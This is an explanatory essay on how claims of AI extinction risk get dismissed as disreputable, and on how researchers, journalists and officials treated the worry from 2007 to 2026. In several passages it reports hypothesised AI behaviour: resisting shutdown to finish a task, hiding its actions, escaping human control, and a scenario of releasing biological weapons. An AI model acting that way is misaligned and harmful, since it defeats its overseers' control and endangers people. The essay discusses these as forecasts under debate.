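# Dismissing AI extinction risk as disreputable, and how the dismissal is answered

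## What does it mean to dismiss AI risk as disreputable?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction. A broader term, existential risk, also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. Most of the debate is about how capable AI will become, what it will pursue, and whether anyone will be able to stop it. Some critics instead make the status argument, rejecting the claim that AI might cause extinction on the basis of who does or does not believe it. They say that serious researchers do not hold this view, or that it lies outside respectable debate, and conclude that it is probably false or not worth discussing.

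The claim being dismissed is that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and "we don't know how to do that safely", as Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, put it in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Such a system might pursue a goal in a way its makers did not intend, and people might then be an obstacle to it, even if it hated no one. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* describes how a system might prevent people from switching it off simply because shutdown would leave its task unfinished. If the system is more capable than the people trying to stop it, it escapes their control, and humanity may not survive what it does next. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, means extinction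 literally, "like the last human drawing the last breath", as he told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The claim is a forecast about later systems. Today's systems cannot cause such a loss of control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026); AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

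### The Overton window

Critics and defenders often discuss respectability in terms of the Overton window, an idea from American state politics. Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he wanted to explain to potential donors how a think tank can influence policy without contesting elections or casting votes, according to the Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025). He arranged the possible policies on any issue in a line from least to most government interference. Lehman (2009), the colleague who built a presentation around the idea after Overton's death in 2003, wrote that only a range of neighbouring policies on that line is politically acceptable at any one time. Politicians who choose a policy outside the range risk losing their seats.

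Overton had imagined a brochure with a moving part. Lehman demonstrated the idea for Michigan Capitol Confidential by laying a plastic window over a legal pad numbered 0 to 100 down the side, so that only 30 to 60 showed. Anyone who wanted a 20 per cent tax rate would have to slide the plastic. In the Mackinac Center's example, the government has no part in education at one end of the line, and every child must attend a federal school at the other. Virtually no politician endorses either.

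In this model, an idea is outside the window if voicing it would hurt a politician politically, whether or not the idea is true. The Mackinac Center says that falsehoods can move the window as easily as facts can. It gives the example of the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which increased support for the war. Prohibition was once inside the window in the United States and is now far outside it, though alcohol's effects on the body haven't changed.

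Applying the term "Overton window" to AI extinction risk also stretches it in two ways. First, Overton was describing policies, whereas "AI could kill everyone" is a forecast. People may be free to state the forecast but not to propose the policies it suggests, such as a ban on building more capable systems. Second, Overton had in mind politicians who fear voters, whereas researchers fear colleagues, hiring committees and funders. The looser usage is now common, and by 2016 The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* defined the term as the acceptable range of public discourse. With so many audiences, there is no reason to expect a single window. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written during a year at OpenAI, thought the fear of AI destroying the world "so firmly within the Overton Window" that Henry Kissinger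 was pondering it in the *Wall Street Journal*. The same fear can still be awkward for a junior academic to raise at a faculty meeting.

### Three claims that travel together

A person who calls the worry disreputable may be making any of three claims, and often makes all of them at once:

- Claim A: few serious researchers believe that AI could cause human extinction.
- Claim B: so it is probably false.
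- Claim C: so one should not discuss it, fund work on it or associate with people who do.

A speaker can easily move from the top of this list to the bottom, as in this invented conversation. A doctoral student asks her supervisor whether her thesis could include a chapter on how a future AI system might escape its operators. "Nobody serious works on that," he says. She asks whether he means the idea has no merit. "If it had any, the good people would have noticed by now." She offers to send him a paper. "Send it if you like, but keep it out of the thesis. You'll be looking for a job in two years and you don't want to be the robot apocalypse person."

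The supervisor started with a report about his colleagues and ended with careers advice. His argument relied on the worry being unfounded, but he gave that claim only one sentence, and neither he nor the student said anything about how AI systems behave. His advice may well be sound, since a hiring committee can penalize a candidate for a true belief as readily as for a false one. But the student could easily go home thinking she has heard a reason to believe the worry is unfounded.

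Published versions are more careful. *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), quotes Dubhashi and Lappin on the "singularity", the supposed point at which machines improve themselves far beyond human ability. They argued that its probability was "exceedingly small", and added that this was "the view of most researchers at the forefront of AI research". Because they had also given arguments of their own, a reader cannot tell how much weight they meant the head count to carry. Yampolskiy answers claim A by denying that most researchers think this. He answers claim B by saying that the count would be irrelevant anyway, because if every mathematician believed that 2 + 2 = 5 they would all be wrong. This second reply is too quick, because the belief of people who are in a position to know can still be evidence, even though it does not make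 a thing true. Yampolskiy relies on such evidence himself a few pages earlier, where he points out that on cancer we listen to oncologists and ignore lawyers. He also defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts the "scientific consensus on AI risk", so his own case relies on what experts believe.

Claim A is a factual claim about what researchers think, so it can be tested by collecting names, as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander did in a list he published in 2015, or by running a survey. Either method first needs a definition of who counts as believing in the risk and who counts as "serious". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, while telling CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". He thinks survival more likely than not, but he is plainly worried, so whether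 he counts as a believer depends on the definition. A critic who counts only the convinced and a defender who counts everyone above 10 per cent could truthfully describe the same set of answers in opposite terms. The word "serious" is a bigger problem, because if worrying about extinction is enough to show that a researcher is not serious, claim A is true by definition and no survey could disprove it.

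Claim B is an inference, and even a perfect survey would not settle it, because it depends on why researchers hold their opinions and whether those opinions would be different if the danger were real. A contributor to *New Scientist* described making this inference in *Facing AI extinction* (2023). Before 2012 the writer already knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but "figured researchers must have good reasons not to be worried". Ten years of working in the field led the writer to think that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". This is one person's testimony, from someone who has since come to worry, so it is weak evidence of how good other researchers' reasons are. But it does show how an insider came to make the inference, by assuming that good reasons existed without having heard them. People often defer to specialists in this way, usually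 sensibly, but it is hard to say when they should.

Claim C is practical advice, so it should be judged by its likely consequences. It does not follow from claim B. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty thinks it almost certainly won't happen, yet with 8.3 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 166 million expected deaths, which seems enough to justify discussing the risk. (Yampolskiy goes much further and multiplies the "tiniest probability" by an infinite value, a method that would justify spending on nearly anything.) A person can also accept claim C while thinking the danger real. One objection Yampolskiy collects, which he labels "Keep it Quiet", is that public talk of the danger might cost AI research its funding, bring in regulation or set off another "AI winter", a period in which money and interest dry up. Better arguments that AI is dangerous will not persuade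 someone with this worry to speak, but a change in the consequences of speaking might. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, was an attempt to make speaking easier. Its preamble says that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the gravest risks, and that the statement is meant partly to show how many experts share them. Silence also makes claim A look stronger, because researchers who take the advice do not appear on lists of those who are concerned.

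### Objections to the substance

Many people reject the claim without appealing to anyone's standing. Some argue, for example, that current methods will not produce such systems. This objection is about engineering, and it would be no stronger or weaker if every computer science professor changed sides.

Part of the dispute between the psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander is about the nature of intelligence, and doesn't involve anyone's reputation. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker argues that intelligence is not a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through people to a superintelligence. He says an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3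 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass us.

Other critics accept superintelligence for the sake of argument and ask how it would kill everyone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains that he has never seen people worried about extinction address this question with any sophistication. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, describes one scenario. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with the passage in which an AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities and later triggers them with a chemical spray. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that building a pathogen depends on getting the sequence, the temperature and the order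 of assembly right, and that one misplaced piece ruins it. The physician Vinay Prasad, in *Is there a ‘10%’ chance AI kills us all*, adds that natural selection would work against the attacker, since milder and more transmissible variants tend to displace deadlier ones, as Omicron displaced earlier Covid variants.

These are serious difficulties for one route to extinction. Believers usually respond that a future AI could instead trick a human into building the virus, or run an automated laboratory of its own. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects, also in Scripps News, that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Her objection has some force against a forecast whose defenders can always propose another method of killing, but less against narrower premises that people can test, such as the claim that AI systems will resist shutdown.

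Winning the argument about status would not change such critics' minds. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, accepts that AI researchers in surveys call extinction a plausible outcome and that hundreds of them signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. He thus gives up claim A at the start, but this does not weaken his argument that killing every human would be much harder than people suppose.

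The two kinds of objection often appear in the same sentence. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced a passage in which Pinker accused people worried about the risk of piling one dubious assumption on another, a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" that they share with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. Removing the parenthesis leaves his criticism of their method intact. In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade said that the arguments do not hold water, that they are "sci-fi" and that they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". Without the last two points, he gives no reason for rejecting the arguments.

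In September 2026, Alexander complained that Pinker had said, or had boosted others saying, that people like him live "unconventional lifestyles" and should be "laughed out of the room". Pinker denied having attacked anyone personally, but stood by calling most of the scenarios "preposterous". That word is fair comment as the conclusion of an argument, but someone who uses it without one is mostly telling the audience that no argument is necessary.

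### Marketing, bias and priorities

Another charge, that the warnings are marketing, concerns motive. Prasad argues that the more the public believes AI could wipe out humanity, the more readily it will believe AI can write code or give medical advice, and that frightened legislators may regulate smaller competitors out of existence. This charge is hard to reconcile with claim A. A warning can sell something only if it comes from people the public takes seriously, so a critic who makes both points must hold that these people do not mean what they say.

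The claim that these warnings are insincere has become hard to maintain. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, with a post saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed it. Prasad accepts that the speakers are sincere. Marcus accepts that at least some of them are, and objects instead to the effect of their warnings. He argues that each new alarm brings the AI companies more investment, whatever the speakers intend.

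Critics who accept that the warnings are sincere can still call them biased. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. That is worth taking into account, but it applies to both sides, since Yampolskiy points out that AI researchers' careers and stock options also give them reason to believe that their products are safe. Ball is less even-handed about rank, counting low rank against a warning but not high rank in its favour. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he finds it odd that the resignation of Coxon, "a junior researcher", should have started a panic. He then concedes that nobody can call Hinton junior, but complains that the public is too much in awe of eminent technologists.

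Some critics reach a conclusion close to claim C without questioning anyone's standing or motives. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that more urgent harms should come first because researchers have limited resources. Someone who holds this view can still regard every worried researcher as eminent and honest. Answering it requires comparing the harms and the resources needed to reduce each.

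## How did researchers, the press and governments treat the worry from 2007 to 2026?

The idea that machines might take over is about as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, told people to expect "machines to take control". The machine-learning researcher David Krueger quoted this warning in *Facing AI extinction*, his article for *New Scientist*. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a machine they cannot easily stop had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a cleverer one, which could do the same again. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to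 make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

By 2007 few AI researchers talked like this. Krueger thinks the cause was disappointment after several waves of hype came to nothing. By 2012 most of the field had stopped asking what would happen if it succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had turned to narrower tasks such as driving a car. When people outside the field raised the worry again, researchers attributed it to ignorance and science fiction.

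The worry's standing has risen a good deal since then, but that can mean either that a researcher or a minister can raise the possibility of extinction without losing face, or that people agree extinction might really happen. People can accept the topic without agreeing about the risk. A learned society can study a danger and conclude that there is little to fear, as the main American society for AI research more or less did in 2009.

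### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became well-known sceptics about the danger. The participants talked by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA.

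Horvitz and Selman summarised the panel's findings in August 2009 in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. One of the panel's three groups had considered "concerns expressed by lay people" about where AI research might lead, which science fiction had fed for decades. The group treated the fear of losing control of machines as the pessimistic counterpart to Ray Kurzweil's hopes for a "technological singularity", and called both views radical. The panellists were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

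Horvitz and Selman did not state the rationale. They came closest when they contrasted AI researchers with the biologists of 1975, who had to act fast because they had just learned to modify genes. AI researchers openly called progress in their own field "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Slow progress is a fair reason to think a danger is distant, but it has little bearing on what a far more capable system would do once somebody built it.

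The panel did leave the subject open. Its members agreed that methods for verifying the behaviour of complex systems were worth studying, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical researchers could estimate how likely one was. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the project of that name, a long-running study of AI's effects on society, back to the panel.

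About five years after Asilomar, Selman looked back on the mood there in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk. He wrote that warnings had come "from outside AI" and that the panellists had found them "too alarmist". He now saw a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers", which he attributed to technical progress, without crediting any new argument about the danger. After more than fifty years of trying, researchers had built systems that were starting to see and hear, and they could combine that new ability with decades of work on planning and reasoning. The panel's comfort had depended partly on slow progress, and some of it faded when progress sped up. Selman still found "no consensus on what should be done".

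### From mockery to politeness

The fullest account of how ordinary researchers reacted in the following years is Krueger's memoir, *Diary of a "Doomer": 12+ years arguing about AI risk*. He believes he was the second person to enter the field largely because he feared human extinction. Until he started college in 2007, he thought human-level AI was pure science fiction and didn't know anyone was researching it.

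In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, a leading centre for deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI. Most of the experts he met there, he found, had simply not thought about extinction. Over drinks, a labmate asked the table what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Krueger said that it would probably "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were mad. (He concedes that he does not remember the conversation well.)

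The subject became hard to avoid in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a dry book that sold far better than expected. Bostrom argued that AI would come to far exceed human intelligence and would then probably wipe us out. Krueger remembers that the press coverage annoyed virtually every AI researcher and that many dismissed the book as "philosophy". But Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had been making the same case since at least 2013, when he spoke on a panel at a major AI conference. Krueger had hoped that Russell's support would end the claim that no serious person was worried, but his colleagues dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher, short for "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning took over.

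Each of these dismissals is partly reasonable, since a philosopher or an expert in older methods may well misjudge neural networks. But together they left almost nobody entitled to raise the alarm except deep-learning researchers, whose field had only just started to succeed. Krueger suspects that this success made the idea of danger unwelcome to them. He says that the three most famous, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all played down the risk at the time, though Hinton and Bengio later changed their minds.

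Bengio was one of Krueger's supervisors, and Krueger recalls him saying that people who worried "read too much science fiction". In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter on AI, and Bengio sent his research group an article criticising it. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, and a thread of 66 replies followed, 11 from Bengio. In his first email, which he has reprinted, Krueger wrote that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field".

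He dates a change of tone to about 2016. That year the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented the subject as ordinary machine-learning research, and a leading conference held its first workshop on the subject. People stopped mocking him to his face. He says that when he told strangers at conferences he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would typically answer "That's cool" and describe their own work on computer vision. When he asked whether they worried about AI destroying the world, they would say not really, they mostly thought about their own research. He felt they were treating him like a cult member, politely steering him onto another subject. It had become acceptable to work on the topic, but hardly anyone he met had come to agree with him or wanted to hear his reasons.

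Krueger wrote this account in 2026, long after most of the events, and he had argued for one side throughout. His memories are mainly of people he met in one laboratory and at conferences. The reprinted email is stronger evidence than the talk over drinks. Selman's slides, from around the time of the email thread, give a more encouraging picture, in which a good fraction of researchers had already changed their views. Both accounts could be right, because Selman was describing how soon researchers expected human-level AI, and they could come to expect it sooner without fearing it more.

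### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known dismissal of those years came from Andrew Ng, who had sat on the 2009 panel and by 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. It was the conclusion of an argument in the original interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, though people usually quote it as a one-line joke. The interview dates from about February 2015, when Robohub's *The case against killer robots* linked to it.

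Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from "turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Centuries from now, he said, people might be dying of pollution on a colonised Mars, and somebody might ask how he could not care, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. As evidence that this was far off, he said translation programs had been trained on nearly every parallel English and Chinese text, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

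This objection is about timing, and it leaves open that the danger might be real one day. Its strength depends on how far off the danger is and how long it would take to prepare. Ng gave a rough estimate of how far off it was but didn't say how long preparation would take. When the interviewer asked about the next forty years, Ng talked about algorithms, and the interviewer told readers that he had not answered.

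Most of the appeal to status came from the interviewer, who introduced Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as "people who are not intimately familiar with today's technologies" and Ng as a man who built AI for a living. Ng also appealed to status when he spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology". Yet according to the same article, Demis Hassabis, who was also building AI, had made an ethics board a condition of selling his company, DeepMind, to Google.

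A year later, Ng repeated a shorter version of the comparison at a conference in San Francisco. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he said, according to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. He did not object to committees on the subject but said "I don't want to be on it", although he had been a member of the 2009 panel. The night before the conference, a Google program had won at the board game Go. Ng's shorter version left out the argument about Mars colonists and the estimate of hundreds of years, so the audience mostly heard that the worry was silly. A listener who remembered only the joke could not have noticed if the estimate later turned out to be wrong.

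### Laughter at the White House

Krueger thinks the next big change in attitudes came when researchers began to see, in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the kinds of problem that he and others had predicted. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In March 2023, more than a thousand people, including Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thought the letter too mild. He wrote in an op-ed that a moratorium should be "indefinite and worldwide", according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

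On 30 March 2023, in the White House briefing room, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the letter's signatories wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, gave a sober answer about a "comprehensive process". Then, according to the White House transcript, Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's warning that without a pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked if she agreed that this "does not sound good". The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who told him that his delivery was "quite something". "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She mentioned the comprehensive process again and told him that "we are taking this very seriously". After more laughter she thanked him for the drama and moved on.

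Krueger opened his *New Scientist* article with this scene to show how lightly people took the danger. He wrote that Jean-Pierre could not suppress her laughter when someone asked whether it was "crazy" to worry about everyone dying. In the transcript, she laughs a moment earlier, at the deadpan understatement, and answers the "crazy" question without joking. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of official contempt than he suggested, and is better evidence about the press. Reporters in the room laughed three more times in the next few exchanges, and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the "looming robot apocalypse" as comedy. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, also led with the laughter, though the subheading mentioned that some AI experts were concerned.

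Leaders' tone changed within weeks. When a reporter asked President Biden on 4 April 2023 whether AI was dangerous, he replied "It remains to be seen. Could be", according to Miller's Associated Press report, *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products* (2023). In early May he told the heads of the leading AI companies that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023). Altman also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction.

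On 1 June, nine weeks after the laughter, Biden told graduating Air Force cadets that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office, and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning". Musto (2023), in *Biden says artificial intelligence scientists worried about tech overtaking human thinking*, also reported that John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, said the government took the issue "extremely seriously". Biden did not say that he shared the scientists' worry, and he did not mention extinction.

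Writers who were not persuaded also stopped treating the people who worried as cranks. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, compared the superintelligence those people imagined to a monster from H. P. Lovecraft. The essay continued, "It sounds like science fiction, but these people are serious", and noted that Hinton and Bengio were among them.

### "Doomer", hype and capture

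Once the worry was easier to raise, "doomer" caught on among critics as a new name for the people who raised it. Krueger says that nobody used the word when he argued with Bengio, though the attitude behind it was much the same. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* applied it to AI critics who "rose to fame" after ChatGPT's release by saying that AI would soon kill us. Their message spread through open letters and television interviews. The newsletter conceded that they might have reached their conclusions in good faith, but complained that others were exploiting them.

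The word "doomer" covers a wide range of beliefs. *Varieties of Doom* gives its author's former estimate of the chance of doom as 12 per cent, but considers "doom" too vague for the number to mean much. It says that people decided at some point that any estimate over 10 per cent made someone a "doomer", because at that level it was supposedly obvious what one should do about AI. That rule groups someone who puts the chance of survival at 88 per cent with Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die. A critic who answers "the doomers" can therefore refute the most extreme of them and appear to have answered the rest.

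The grounds for ridicule changed too. In 2015 Ng called the worry silly because he thought dangerous AI was centuries away. A decade later, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, critics routinely mocked doomers for saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, was imminent. Russell replied that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". Most of the worried people the journalist interviewed had moved their forecasts slightly later over the previous year. A forecast that is wrong by a few years does little to show that a superintelligence would be safe, though repeated errors would give people good reason to trust such forecasters less.

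People worried about extinction also changed how they made their case. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) observed that short statements and open letters are easier to dismiss than long reports, and gave as an example *AI 2027*, with its data, appendices and "rambling footnotes". It judged this "academic ornamentation" more persuasive, "substance aside", which reflects rather badly on the audience. If footnotes can raise a claim's standing without improving the argument, its standing depends partly on presentation.

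Two other charges, hype and regulatory capture, concern the people who gain from the warnings. Krueger regards "AI is all hype" as the modern version of "too far off to worry about", with the added charge that the warnings are marketing. He answers that people were worried before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and the dates support him. Good wrote in 1965, and the AAAI panel met in 2009, a year before DeepMind was founded. The companies therefore didn't invent the worry, but this doesn't answer Marcus's complaint that they profit from it.

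Prasad fears that frightened legislators will produce what is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of a takeover overblown and fears a different sort of capture. TVW reported in November 2026 that he calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI "will mediate all of our information diet". His objection is a rival forecast about who will hold power, and it doesn't depend on the standing of the people who fear extinction.

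In 2009 the AAAI panel thought the people worried about AI knew too little about it. That complaint became hard to defend once some of the people who built the systems were giving the warning. Newer critics more often say that those who give the warning have too much to gain from AI, an objection that gets stronger the closer a speaker is to the industry.

### What officials say now

Vice President J. D. Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a detailed account of human extinction, according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*. That he read it doesn't show that he believed it.

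The sharpest public disagreement among officials came in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. On 10 September, Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that AI researchers backed Coxon's warning and the Pentagon rejected it. The next day Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, wrote that President Trump had no concerns about extinction, in a week when staff at AI laboratories, American lawmakers and the European Union were all calling for limits. Mockery also continued, and in a CNN headline reproduced in Sugata AI's *AI and the end of humanity?*, one Trump official answered the fear with "OK, 'doomer'", a play on the younger generation's put-down "OK, boomer".

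Trump's policy is less relaxed than his remark suggests. He has signed executive orders to limit states' power to regulate AI, and he stresses the need to beat China. But TVW reported that he has also set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers let American intelligence agencies examine their most advanced models before release. A government might want to inspect these models because they can be used for hacking, for example, without believing that they threaten humanity.

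In November 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people might lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* collected the reactions in Congress. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She asked how many more "engineers and scientists at the world's leading AI companies" would have to warn Congress before it acted. Senator Bernie Sanders also cited the concern of "some of the world's leading scientists". Both relied largely on the eminence of those who hold the view, which is the status argument in reverse. Nobody yet knows whether the ban Ansari proposed is inside the Overton window.

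British ministers have gone further than American ones. In December 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, read a committee of MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The institute warned that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, and that current models might build future ones without human involvement. Burnham wanted internationally recognised guardrails, and promised Britain would lead the effort when it chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

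Later that week Times Radio asked his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether he agreed with an expert who had said that the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he said, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. In 2009, by contrast, a panel of leading researchers had wanted to reassure the public about such fears. Narayan then turned immediately to a second worry, that Britain would depend on foreign companies as it had in the last wave of technology. He said the way to reduce the risks in the long term was to "build this stuff here, shaped by our values".

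## Have prominent AI researchers endorsed the warning, and what does that prove?

In 2026 Ansari and Sanders cited worried scientists, a rebuttal that was already more than ten years old. Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), an early and careful version, lists eminent people in the field who had said that superhuman AI might come soon or might be dangerous.

Alexander recalled that around 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were concerned, people told him instead that the real experts were not. As examples, he cited a *Popular Science* article called "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better", the interview in which Andrew Ng mentioned overpopulation on Mars, and a post by Ramez Naam on the blog Marginal Revolution. Naam pointed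 out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and asked what actual researchers thought. Alexander complained that such articles kept quoting the same few sceptics, chiefly Ng and Yann LeCun, without mentioning whether anyone in the field disagreed with them.

### Who was on Alexander's list

Alexander included only "the most prestigious researchers", meaning full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or respected scientists at big companies. They had to work in AI or machine learning and to have made several strong statements in support of "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". Because of the "and/or", people could qualify if they expected superhuman AI soon but did not expect it to do any harm.

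He found ten living researchers and added Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Stuart Russell wrote that machines with the wrong values and growing abilities might cause "species-ending problems". Russell answered colleagues who thought any danger was centuries away by pointing out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. David McAllester, who chaired the group on long-term control for the AAAI's 2009 panel, thought that machines would one day design better versions of themselves, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He expected the early stages to be safe and to leave time to think about the later ones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s and that the risks would become practically important after that. Richard Sutton,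 co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".

Alexander's choice of the roboticist Hans Moravec is stranger. Moravec predicted that machines would surpass people by 2050 and end our domination of the world, and he welcomed this because he regarded intelligent robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision, said he was taking the idea of a singularity very seriously but would mostly keep to facts and leave opinions out. Neither man warned of a catastrophe in the passages Alexander quoted.

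A strict critic could therefore reject several names on the list, but enough would remain to refute the claim that no serious researcher was worried. The list also answered a complaint David Krueger's colleagues had made about Russell, that only people attached to older methods took the danger seriously. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the world's most advanced neural networks, had said that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable".

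The list did not show how common such views were. Alexander chose the names himself, and he thanked people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations devoted to the danger, for their help. One of his quotations suggests that the researchers he listed were unusual. McAllester had written that most computer science academics "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence", and people who think AI will never really succeed are unlikely to worry that it will cause extinction.

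In the comments on the post, a reader compared worried AI researchers to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars. He argued that people who are hopeful about such things are more likely to enter the field, so their presence there is unsurprising. Alexander replied that he could accept this argument from anyone who did not also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, because applying both rules would mean trusting nobody. Another reader answered that both groups might be untrustworthy. That reader may be right, but then Ng and LeCun are untrustworthy too, and their calm is no reason to relax.

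### A short-lived agreement

Alexander worried that his list would suggest a bitter controversy where he saw none. The sceptics he had read argued that human-level AI was nowhere near and that demanding bans on AI research was idiotic. He agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. In his summary, both sides thought that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary problems and that nobody should panic or try to ban research, with sceptics stressing the second point and believers the first.

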